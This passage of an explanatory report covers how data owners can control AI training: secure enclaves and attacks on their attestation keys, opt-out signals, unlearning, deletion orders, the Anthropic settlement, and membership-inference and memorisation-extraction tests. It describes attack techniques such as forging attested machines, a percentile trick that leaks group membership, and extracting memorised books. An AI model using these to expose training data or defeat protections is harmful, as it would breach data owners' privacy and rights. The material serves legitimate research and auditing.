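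*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for older GPUs without this protection. A small trusted program on the main processor keeps the model and adds the noise for differential privacy. An ordinary GPU does the heavy computation, and the program recomputes a random part of the results to check them. An auditor can then trust that the developer followed the privacy settings. But because the GPU isn't protected, its operator can still see the training data.

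### Why it matters who owns the server

TEEs offer much less protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, states that users must trust the machine's physical host not to attack the hardware. In a cloud, the host is usually the company whose software the TEE is supposed to guard against. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have tended to accept weaker physical protection in return for speed.

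In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the keys that sign attestations and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a signing key could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, and a key service would then send it the key to the hospital's scans. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, though the attacker also needs control of the operating system. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its design was never meant to stop physical attacks.

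Other weaknesses can be exploited with software alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one such flaw, for which AMD has released or scheduled fixes. An operator may also learn from side channels, such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. AMD's *SNPeek* treats these leaks as a known problem that the technology does not promise to prevent, although newer processors reduce some of them.

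A developer that trains in its own data centre therefore has the same advantage as the owner of a DVD player, which is physical possession of the device meant to restrict it. A hospital would be safer if it required the developer to rent servers from an independent company, but this is harder to arrange with Google or Microsoft because they run their own clouds.

### What can leave through the model

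A TEE can keep the scans secret during training, but the model it releases may have memorised some of them. Juels and Koushanfar warn that attackers can extract training data from a model even if its developer never saw the data. If the developer publishes the weights, the hardware can no longer control how they are used, and the hospital must again rely on a licence.

Styx avoids this by keeping the model encrypted and answering only queries. Zhao and colleagues accept that queries can still leak information and try to limit the leak. But ten queries a minute is more than five million a year, so hospital A could still collect a great deal of information. A limit on the total number of queries or differential privacy during training would give stronger protection.

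### Who checks the approved program?

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the hospital approves a training program with a security flaw, the TEE will still run it.

Cheu and colleagues give an example of how subtle such a flaw can be. To decide how much noise to add, Google's system first estimates how many groups a typical upload contributes to, using the 83rd percentile. Suppose it calculated the exact percentile, and an attacker wanted to know whether Alice's upload belongs only to the group "normal" or also to the group "embarrassing". The attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to both. When the system sorts all 100 uploads by their number of groups, the 83rd value is 1 if Alice is in one group and 2 if she is in both. The percentile reveals which groups Alice is in, even though the hardware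 works perfectly. Google's system prevents this by adding noise to the percentile as well.

Few hospitals could find a flaw like this themselves. They could share the cost of an independent review, or use open-source programs that many people have examined. Every update changes the hash and needs a new approval, so this approach suits a stable program better than a research project whose code changes daily. Developers would also lose some of their usual tools. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia disables detailed performance measurements of protected GPUs because they could leak data.

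### Why software can't check "research only"

All these systems check facts that a computer can observe, such as a program's hash, an organisation's identity, the number of records or the number of uses. As in data spaces, none of these facts shows the purpose, because a university and an insurer could train the same cancer classifier with the same program for different purposes.

Castro Fernandez and colleagues faced a related problem. Their Station would automatically record most facts about a dataset, but a person would have to explain why the dataset exists. Google's access policy doesn't restrict what the data is used for much either. It fixes the privacy settings but not the instructions for the language model that sorts transcripts, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever those instructions are. An analyst could therefore ask a different question about the same uploads, as long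 as the published answer was noisy enough.

The hospital can replace the purpose restriction with conditions that software can check. It could admit only accredited research groups, approve a program that produces only a classifier for one disease, and let only those groups query the classifier. An ethics committee could review each project before the key service accepts its program. These conditions would exclude the insurer, but they would not stop a researcher from passing it the classifier's answers.

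### Why would a developer agree to this?

A developer that uses such a system gives up the freedom to inspect the data, change the program at will and publish the weights. It will accept this only if it can't get equally useful data on easier terms. The approach therefore fails for the newspaper's published article, because the developer can train on the second site's copy without a key.

Private data gives its owners more bargaining power. Juels and Koushanfar argue that developers are running out of good public text, while data behind logins may be about a hundred times as plentiful. They also suggest paying contributors or giving them a share in the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives the developer some protection too, because it hides the model's weights, as well as the data, from the cloud company.

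Hospitals are the clearest case for this approach. They have data that developers can't easily get elsewhere, legal reasons to restrict it, and a small number of identifiable partners. Companies that pool confidential data are in a similar position. The carmaker's supplier, for example, could let an approved program train a model to predict delivery risks without showing the carmaker a list of its own suppliers.

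Businesses can already buy this kind of protection for running models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that the AI company Cohere offers a service that hides customers' data from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish the service's code so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't store or leak data. A newspaper could use a similar system to license unpublished material, such as reporters' notes or an archive it has never put online.

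## What happens when permission is withdrawn after training?

A hospital that controls its scans through a key service can prevent further training by withholding the key, but it can't undo training that has already happened. When a data owner changed their mind, EnCoRe at least sent the change to every recorded recipient. Web preferences have no equivalent mechanism. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a change to robots.txt applies to an article only after the crawler has fetched the new file and then fetched the article again.

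This rule spares developers from rechecking billions of stored pages every day, but it can have a result publishers don't expect. A newspaper that decides to refuse training may also block the crawler to be safe. The crawler then never fetches the newspaper's articles again, so under the draft the refusal never applies to the copies it already has.

### Following a late opt-out

Suppose the newspaper had allowed training in August and changed its preference to "train-ai=n" on 1 October.

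The next crawl records the refusal if the crawler revisits the article. The archive then has an August copy marked "allowed" and an October copy marked "disallowed". A developer who deduplicates the two crawls together and applies the most restrictive statement will drop both copies, so a later refusal can also remove older data. A developer who uses only the August crawl will still find the article marked "allowed". The same rule would wrongly let an old refusal override a publisher's newer permission. Storing the date of each statement would solve this, provided both statements came from the same publisher.

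A developer can quickly delete the article from its own corpus once it finds the right row. Published datasets are harder to correct. Their makers can release a new version without the article, but they usually can't notify everyone who downloaded the old one. They could publish a list of withdrawn documents, but users would have to remember to check it before each training run.

None of this changes a model that has already been trained on the article. Other developers may also have fine-tuned that model or trained new ones on text it generated, and the original developer may not know those models exist.

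### Retraining all or part of the model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exact from approximate methods. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so retraining without the withdrawn data could produce many slightly different models. An exact method has to produce each of these models with the same probability as retraining would.

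The obvious way to remove the withdrawn data's influence exactly is to retrain the model from the beginning without that data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run of three days on 512 GPUs for a model with 7 billion parameters. A developer might accept a run like that once, but not for every request. It could instead collect requests and leave all the withdrawn data out of the next model it already plans to train. This requires little extra computing, but the old model stays in use until then.

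Sharded training, also called SISA, reduces the retraining needed after each deletion. Suppose a developer divides its data into ten equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. If the newspaper's article is in the third shard, the developer deletes it and retrains only the third model, because the other nine were not trained on it. If training all ten models took three days, retraining one takes about seven hours on the same machines.

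Saved checkpoints reduce the retraining further. Suppose the software trains on each shard in ten slices and saves the model after every slice. If the article is in the seventh slice, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved after the sixth and repeats training on the last four, which is 4% of the original work. For an article in a random slice, the average is 5.5%.

The amount of retraining that sharding avoids shrinks quickly as the number of items to delete grows. Four copies of the article, placed at random, would affect 3.4 of the ten shards on average, and 20 unrelated deletions would affect almost nine. Deduplication therefore reduces the retraining needed for later deletions, as does putting data that owners are likely to withdraw in the same shard.

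The survey calls the overhead of sharding prohibitive for large language models. If the data is split into ten shards, each model learns from only a tenth of it, and the developer has to run all ten models to answer a question. The developer also has to choose this design before training starts.

### Giving each owner a removable part

In FlexOlmo, the developer trains a public model on web text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes its weights, and trains an additional module on its own data. The developer then joins the modules, and a router chooses which modules process each token. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router.

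Shi and colleagues built a version with a public module and seven others, including one trained on news. It averaged 52.4 points across a set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news module lowered its score for writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Keeping the data apart can reduce performance. In a smaller experiment with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so only half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

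Removing a module completely removes its data only if the data isn't anywhere else in the model. Shi and colleagues say that complete removal is guaranteed, but they designed their datasets not to overlap and used a classifier to take news articles out of the public web text. In practice, another site's copy of a newspaper's article could easily end up in the public module, and deleting the newspaper's module wouldn't remove it.

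An optional last step also weakens the guarantee. After joining the modules, the developer can tune the router on public text that resembles the owners' data. The remaining router entries then adapt to the news module's presence, so strictly removing that module would require repeating the tuning without it. This takes fairly little compute, since the tuning uses 5 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion for training each module.

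Owners can withdraw all their data with almost no effort, but withdrawing one article means retraining the module. People who have already downloaded the model keep the old module and might extract some of the data from it. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving the model the beginning of each of 10,000 mathematical documents. They recovered 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not been trained on the mathematical data.

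### Does approximate unlearning remove information or hide it?

Most developers have one large model with no removable parts. Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's weights directly, for example by training it to predict the unwanted text badly while preserving its other abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining. In the formal version, a developer proves that the result is close to a model retrained without the withdrawn data, with closeness measured by ε and δ as in differential privacy. Methods for large language models generally come without such a proof, so researchers have to test whether they work.

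Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. The other facts couldn't be guessed from the retrained ones, so a model that had lost them should still have failed. But retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which means the facts had mostly stayed in the weights.

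*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why unlearned information can return. Current unlearning methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and further training easily restores those patterns. The paper proposes changing the weaker patterns instead. In tests on knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and the dates of events, much less came back after further training. The method makes the information harder to recover, but the tests don't prove that the information is gone.

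Hiding the article may be enough for a newspaper that only wants a chatbot to stop reciting it, unless the developer releases the weights, because anyone could then train the model further to recover the text.

These tests also don't measure what the newspaper asked for. If ten other papers reported the same flood, a model retrained without this article would still be able to answer questions about the flood. A model that can no longer answer them has lost too much information, and may still contain the article's wording.

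### Orders to delete models

A regulator can avoid these difficulties by ordering a company to delete the whole model. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete within ninety days any models "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

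This is strict inheritance. Any use of the data is enough to require deleting the model, so nobody has to measure how much the data influenced it. Deletion seems reasonable for a face recognition system built from photos the company shouldn't have used. For a general-purpose model trained on billions of documents, only a few of them improper, deleting the model would destroy a great deal of lawful work.

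Later orders added further requirements. A settlement with Weight Watchers covered models built from children's data and, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report, also banned the company from "using or benefitting from" the data without parental consent. The FTC's proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete photos from its face recognition system, along with the algorithms built from them. The order also required Rite Aid to direct third parties to do the same, which it could do only if it knew who they were.

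Data can circulate for years before anyone acts. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in April 2026 Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. The settlement that prompted the deletion was with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. It carried no fine, but it prohibits them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

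Such orders may become rarer. On the day of that settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", Law360 reports, though he didn't rule them out.

### Erasure requests in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and the right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. A patient might therefore get a scan removed from a hospital's dataset but not from a finished research model.

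The consequences for a trained model depend largely on whether its weights contain personal data, and European authorities have answered that question differently. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, so people can make requests about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said each model must be assessed individually and counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. The board also said authorities could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, if that is proportionate. France's authority, the CNIL, favours retraining where it is practical and accepts measures such as output filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

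The Board's test seems to fit the evidence better, since models do memorise some text. It also makes each request depend on technical tests that the person making it can't run.

The newspaper can't use these rights for its own articles, although a person named in an article could. European copyright law lets developers keep copies made for text and data mining for as long as the mining requires. It doesn't specify what happens to those copies if the publisher reserves its rights later.

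### What the Anthropic settlement requires

The authors whose books Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries had never given permission, but their settlement shows what owners can obtain afterwards. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and every copy made from them, within thirty days after final judgment. Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep copies it made by scanning books, even of the same titles.

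The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or change any model. In it, Anthropic states that it didn't train its commercially released language models on any part of the two pirated datasets. If that is true, those models have nothing from the datasets to unlearn, but the authors depend on Anthropic's word.

A federal judge approved the class action settlement between authors and Anthropic on 20 July 2026. One author had asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, but the judge rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The authors gave up claims over past copying and training, but not over the models' outputs or anything after 25 August 2025. The payment does not give Anthropic a licence to train on the books in future.

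Anthropic had until 19 August, thirty days after the judgment, to destroy the files, except any it was legally required to preserve. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Anthropic may have to keep some files as evidence. Several appeals followed the approval, mostly about lawyers' fees, but the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November.

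### Records a developer needs before the request arrives

Each remedy depends on lineage records, which link documents to datasets and datasets to models. A developer can't easily reconstruct most of them afterwards.

| Remedy | Records and materials needed |
|---|---|
| Leave the article out of future training | The addresses, dates and policies of all copies, including deleted duplicates |
| Correct published datasets | A list of recipients, or stable document identifiers and a public list of withdrawals |
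| Retrain the whole model | The remaining data, a list of what the run used, and the code and settings |
| Retrain one shard | The same for that shard, plus the article's slice and the saved checkpoints |
| Remove an owner's module | The data behind every module, to check for copies elsewhere |
| Approximate unlearning | The text to unlearn, and similar text to test the result |
| Delete all affected models | Every model built from the data, its derivatives, and who received them |

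In the running example, the developer kept the second site's copy of the article and deleted the newspaper's. If the developer recorded only the second site's address, a search for the newspaper's site will find nothing, and the developer may honestly reply that it doesn't have the article. To avoid this, it needs to have recorded the deleted copy's address too.

Records also determined who could benefit from the Anthropic settlement, which covers 482,460 works. Each has a copyright registration and an ISBN or ASIN (Amazon's product identifier), which helped the lawyers trace its owners. The court had earlier refused to certify a similar class for Books3, another pirated collection, partly because its metadata was too poor to identify the books and authors reliably. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer may face fewer claims over data that nobody can identify.

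If the developer erases every trace of the article, it can't recognise the next copy that a crawler brings in. The developer could delete the text but keep the article's MinHash values and the date of the refusal, then check new documents against those values before each training run.

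## Can testing a model show what it was trained on?

A newspaper that suspects a company of training a model on one of its articles has none of the company's records, but it can send questions to the finished model. A correct answer about the article's subject is weak evidence that the model was trained on the article. For example, some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a model could learn enough for a summary from a book's Wikipedia page. The newspaper therefore needs a test that depends on the article's wording.

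### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on a side effect of training: a model usually predicts text from its training set slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. The simplest score is the loss. For an article of *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. A model that gave every token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 10% per token, the loss would be 2.3.

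Some text is easy to predict even if a model never trained on it, so a low loss doesn't show that the company used the article. A weather report full of stock phrases may have a lower loss than an unusual essay from the training set. The strongest tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains to resemble the company's model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), in which the tester trains some reference models with the article and others without it. Suppose the first group has an average loss of 2.70 on the article and the second group 2.80. A loss of 2.69 from the company's model would suggest that the company used the article, and a loss of 2.81 would suggest that it didn't. LiRA calculates how likely the observed loss is in each group and uses the ratio of the two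 likelihoods as its score.

The tester then chooses a threshold and flags every article that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of training articles that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other articles that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a test can identify any item with confidence. A newspaper also needs this figure before it accuses a company.

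Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### How well it works on language models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA under nearly ideal conditions. The team trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of web datasets, so they knew exactly which data each model had seen. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models went through the data once, as is common in large training runs. Repetition made the test stronger, and the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model made two passes over half as much data.

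Of the 1,000 items that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. Picking items at random would have found about 500, because half of all the items were in the training set. Outsiders testing a commercial model would probably do worse, because they would have to imitate a model whose data and training methods are secret, and few could afford to train even one such model.

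Earlier studies had reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 with tests that take little compute and use no reference models. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of this success came from the dates of the texts. One popular benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the models had trained on, with articles written later. On this benchmark, a test called Min-K%, which uses only the least predictable tokens in a text, reached an AUC of about 0.7. Its AUC fell to about 0.5 when the team compared Wikipedia articles that the dataset's makers had randomly assigned to training or to a held-out set.

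The team then replaced the older articles with other older articles that the models had never trained on. The test still separated them from the post-2023 articles with an AUC of 0.7. It was detecting newer subjects and styles, and would have wrongly flagged articles as training data just because they were older.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in training data, reviews later work and concludes that the reported success of these tests on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers chose the two sets they compared. In one study it reviews, tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters did barely better than chance once the comparison was fair.

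### What a positive result means

Even a fairly good test can mislead if few of the articles it checks were used for training. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles and has reason to think the company trained on 5% of them. The test has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Used in training | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 9,405 | 9,805 |

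The company trained on only 100 of the 195 flagged articles, so a positive result means there is about a 51% chance that it trained on the article. A negative result lowers the chance from 5% to 4.1%, because the test misses four out of five training articles.

The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a positive result would imply a 91% chance of use, but at 5% it would imply only a 17% chance. The answer depends just as much on the starting estimate. If the newspaper had good reason to think the company had used half its articles, a positive result from the original test would imply a 95% chance of use.

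Of LiRA's 1,000 top-rated items, 71% were training data, in a pool where half the items were. By the same calculation, if only 5% of the pool had been training data, an item with an equally high score would have had about a 12% chance of being in the training set. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that the share of LiRA's positives that were correct fell from near-perfect to much lower with realistic starting estimates and models trained to avoid overfitting.

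### The dispute over false positives

To use this calculation in court, the newspaper has to know the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can't know it. The newspaper would have to show how the company's model would have scored this article if the company had left it out. The direct way is to retrain the model many times without the article, which would cost far too much even if the company revealed its data and code.

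Testers therefore use other text as a substitute, and Zhang and colleagues object to each choice. Newer articles differ in date, which could itself affect how well the model predicts them. Articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date are more alike, but if the company collected the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff, neither group was in the training set. Unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version, so a model may predict the published text more accurately even if the company never used it.

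Publication also changes the rest of the web. In Zhang and colleagues' example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a company removes every excerpt of her books from its training data, its model will still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it learned the name from reviews, news stories and fan sites. A test that compares the two versions would wrongly indicate that the company trained on the book.

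Close copies cause a similar problem. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and a company discrediting it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items. If the test were run on a newspaper's article, the similar item could be a rival's story based on the same press release.

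*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to existing tests that is meant to limit the expected share of flagged items that were flagged wrongly. In the example above, that share is 49%.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare each passage with a set of matched passages from outside the training data. (A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, is not the Cooper who wrote about the opt-out token.) If there are *N* comparison passages, then:

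*p* = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high as the newspaper's, *p* is 0.001. A newspaper passage that was not in the training data, and is otherwise like the rest, would have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

That guarantee depends on how closely the comparison text matches the text being tested. In one experiment, the team compared Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 with passages from 2024, so some difference in date remained, and they describe their matching as a best effort. Both sides of the dispute thus agree that a result is only as good as the comparison text, but they disagree about whether an outsider can find text that is good enough.

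A test that is too weak to prove what a model was trained on may still be useful for ranking items. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's scores rank items in a meaningful order. A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which articles to look for first in a developer's records.

### Combining evidence from many documents

A company that trained on one of a newspaper's articles probably trained on thousands. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), tests on single items get weaker as developers use larger datasets and make fewer passes through them, so some researchers now test whole collections. Maini and colleagues call this dataset inference.

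Suppose training on an article raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A test on a single article would have an AUC of only 0.53. But if the newspaper compares 1,000 published articles with 1,000 similar unpublished ones, random differences mostly cancel out. The expected gap between the two averages is 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

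Maini and colleagues turn this into a procedure that a court or regulator could run with access to the model's token probabilities:

1. The newspaper supplies passages it has published and similar passages it has never released, such as drafts. The examiner divides each set in two.
2. Using the first half of each set, the examiner runs many membership tests and fits a simple formula that gives more weight to the tests that best separate published from unpublished text.
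3. The examiner applies the formula to the other halves and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The second and third steps use different passages so that the formula can't succeed by picking up accidental patterns in the passages it was fitted to.

The team tested the method on models with known training data. With about 1,000 passages, it gave a *p*-value below 0.1 for every type of text they tried, and it never raised a false alarm when they compared two sets that the models hadn't trained on. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient because it would allow a false accusation in up to one in ten tests of models that hadn't trained on the text. A court would probably want a stricter threshold, which would require more text.

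Combining documents also magnifies any other difference between the sets. If the drafts are slightly clumsier than the published articles, a large enough sample will produce convincing evidence that a company trained on the published articles, even if it used neither set. A newspaper could avoid this by finishing 2,000 articles and publishing a random half, but few newspapers would hold back 1,000 finished articles for a test. Even with a random split, a positive result might come partly from other sites that quoted the published half.

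A valid positive result would show that the company used at least part of the collection, without identifying which articles. That may be enough for a newspaper that put "train-ai=n" on its whole site, but it wouldn't help a freelancer with a single essay.

### Planting random marks before publication

A publisher can avoid the search for comparison text by planting a random item, called a canary, in an article before publishing it. Suppose the newspaper plants a random nine-digit number. Later, it measures the model's loss on the article with the real number and with 999 other numbers drawn the same way, and ranks the 1,000 numbers from lowest loss to highest. If the company never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is one in 1,000. If the newspaper claims use whenever the real number is among the top *k*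 of *N*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

Zhang and colleagues consider this test sound because the newspaper controls the random draw, so it doesn't have to know what else the company trained on or how the model would have turned out otherwise. The number must carry no meaning, so that nobody writes about it elsewhere. The newspaper should also be able to prove that it chose the number before publication, for example by giving a notary a hash of its list of numbers. Otherwise, the company could argue that the newspaper picked whichever number the model favoured.

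Meeus and colleagues proposed a similar idea called copyright traps, but Zhang and colleagues note that Meeus's group didn't use a ranking test or show how to limit false positives.

A data watermark spreads the mark through the wording instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the publisher's software slightly favours green ones when it writes or rewrites a text. A model trained on enough of this text will favour green tokens too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where ordinary writing would have about nine. The chance of this happening without a watermark is about seven in 100 trillion. They report that a watermark can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. But one newspaper supplies far less than 5% of a web dataset, so watermarks seem more useful for catching someone who fine-tunes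 a model on a small collection.

### Do the marks survive data cleaning?

Testing can detect a mark only if the model has learned it, which usually takes repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting passages at random between zero and 256 times. The models memorised a passage better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the dataset, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training. A canary that appeared once would therefore leave little trace in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

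Repeating the canary makes it easier for a model to learn, but deduplication or a filter for repeated lines may then remove it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a canary hidden in a page's HTML. Readers won't see it there, but text extraction may discard it.

The newspaper could instead put a different number in each of 1,000 articles and compare each with one alternative. If the company used none of the articles, the real numbers should win about 500 comparisons. They would win 560 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Deduplication would not remove the numbers because none would be repeated, but a developer could still filter out strings of digits.

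Marks in the data are less likely to survive rewriting. A model that turns an article into questions and answers will usually drop a meaningless number. A watermark in the choice of words may last longer, but it also weakens as the words change. In a related experiment, Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained software to recognise which of seven language models had written a passage. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. The software relied on the models' natural styles, and planted watermarks may be sturdier.

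Losing a mark makes the test miss real uses, but it doesn't lead to more false accusations. If the mark survives, a positive result would show that the company trained on some copy of the article. The second site may have copied the number with the article, so the result wouldn't prove that the company ignored the newspaper's own "no".

### When a model reproduces the text

The most direct evidence that a model was trained on a work is a long passage that the model reproduces almost word for word. Memorisation means a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it, and extraction means getting the model to produce that text. In the standard research test, the tester gives the model 50 tokens from a work and checks whether it continues with the next 50 tokens (about 37 words).

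The length makes this convincing. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time. At 20% per token, the chance would be about one in 10³⁵.

Short matches are much weaker evidence that a model was trained on a passage. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues had an open model, OLMo 2 32B, continue Wikipedia passages from inside and outside its training data. For ten-token continuations, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the test had a false positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could have come from predictable wording. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

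Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the chance that the model would continue each passage exactly. These are results for three models whose developers trained them on Books3, the pirated collection, which contains both novels:

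| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Each figure is the share of the book covered by passages that the model would reproduce, on average, at least once in 100 tries. Most of the 200 books had figures closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of *Harry Potter*.

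The team also checked for false positives. They tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They then used a book from Books3 to test Phi 4, whose developer hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations, including passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction therefore shows that a model trained on the words, but not which document they came from.

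Commercial models can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them. In response to plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, though most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. A. Feder Cooper disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The method counted matches as short as five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries made from the book, so a model could have assembled some matches from words in the prompt. The researchers also didn't run the same test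 on books the models had never trained on. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the method put memorisation at 20–51% of the book, although no single answer matched the original passage for more than 20 words.

Cooper doesn't dispute the longest matches, which were hundreds of words long. He wrote the critique partly because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the larger figures.

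### Why failure to extract proves nothing

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors who sued Meta. Meta trained its Llama models on the book, yet they reproduce almost none of it. If Kadrey had relied only on extracting text from the models, he might have concluded that Meta never used his book.

A model can store text without readily producing it. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have trained on. Judged against the newer book, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a tester making up to 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word. Finding the rest requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal. A commercial service may also refuse a request or filter the answer.

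Most training text leaves even less evidence. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training items that LiRA had correctly identified and found that none was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Careful deduplication also makes memorisation less likely, so developers who do it leave less evidence, whether or not they follow publishers' restrictions.

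### Choosing a test

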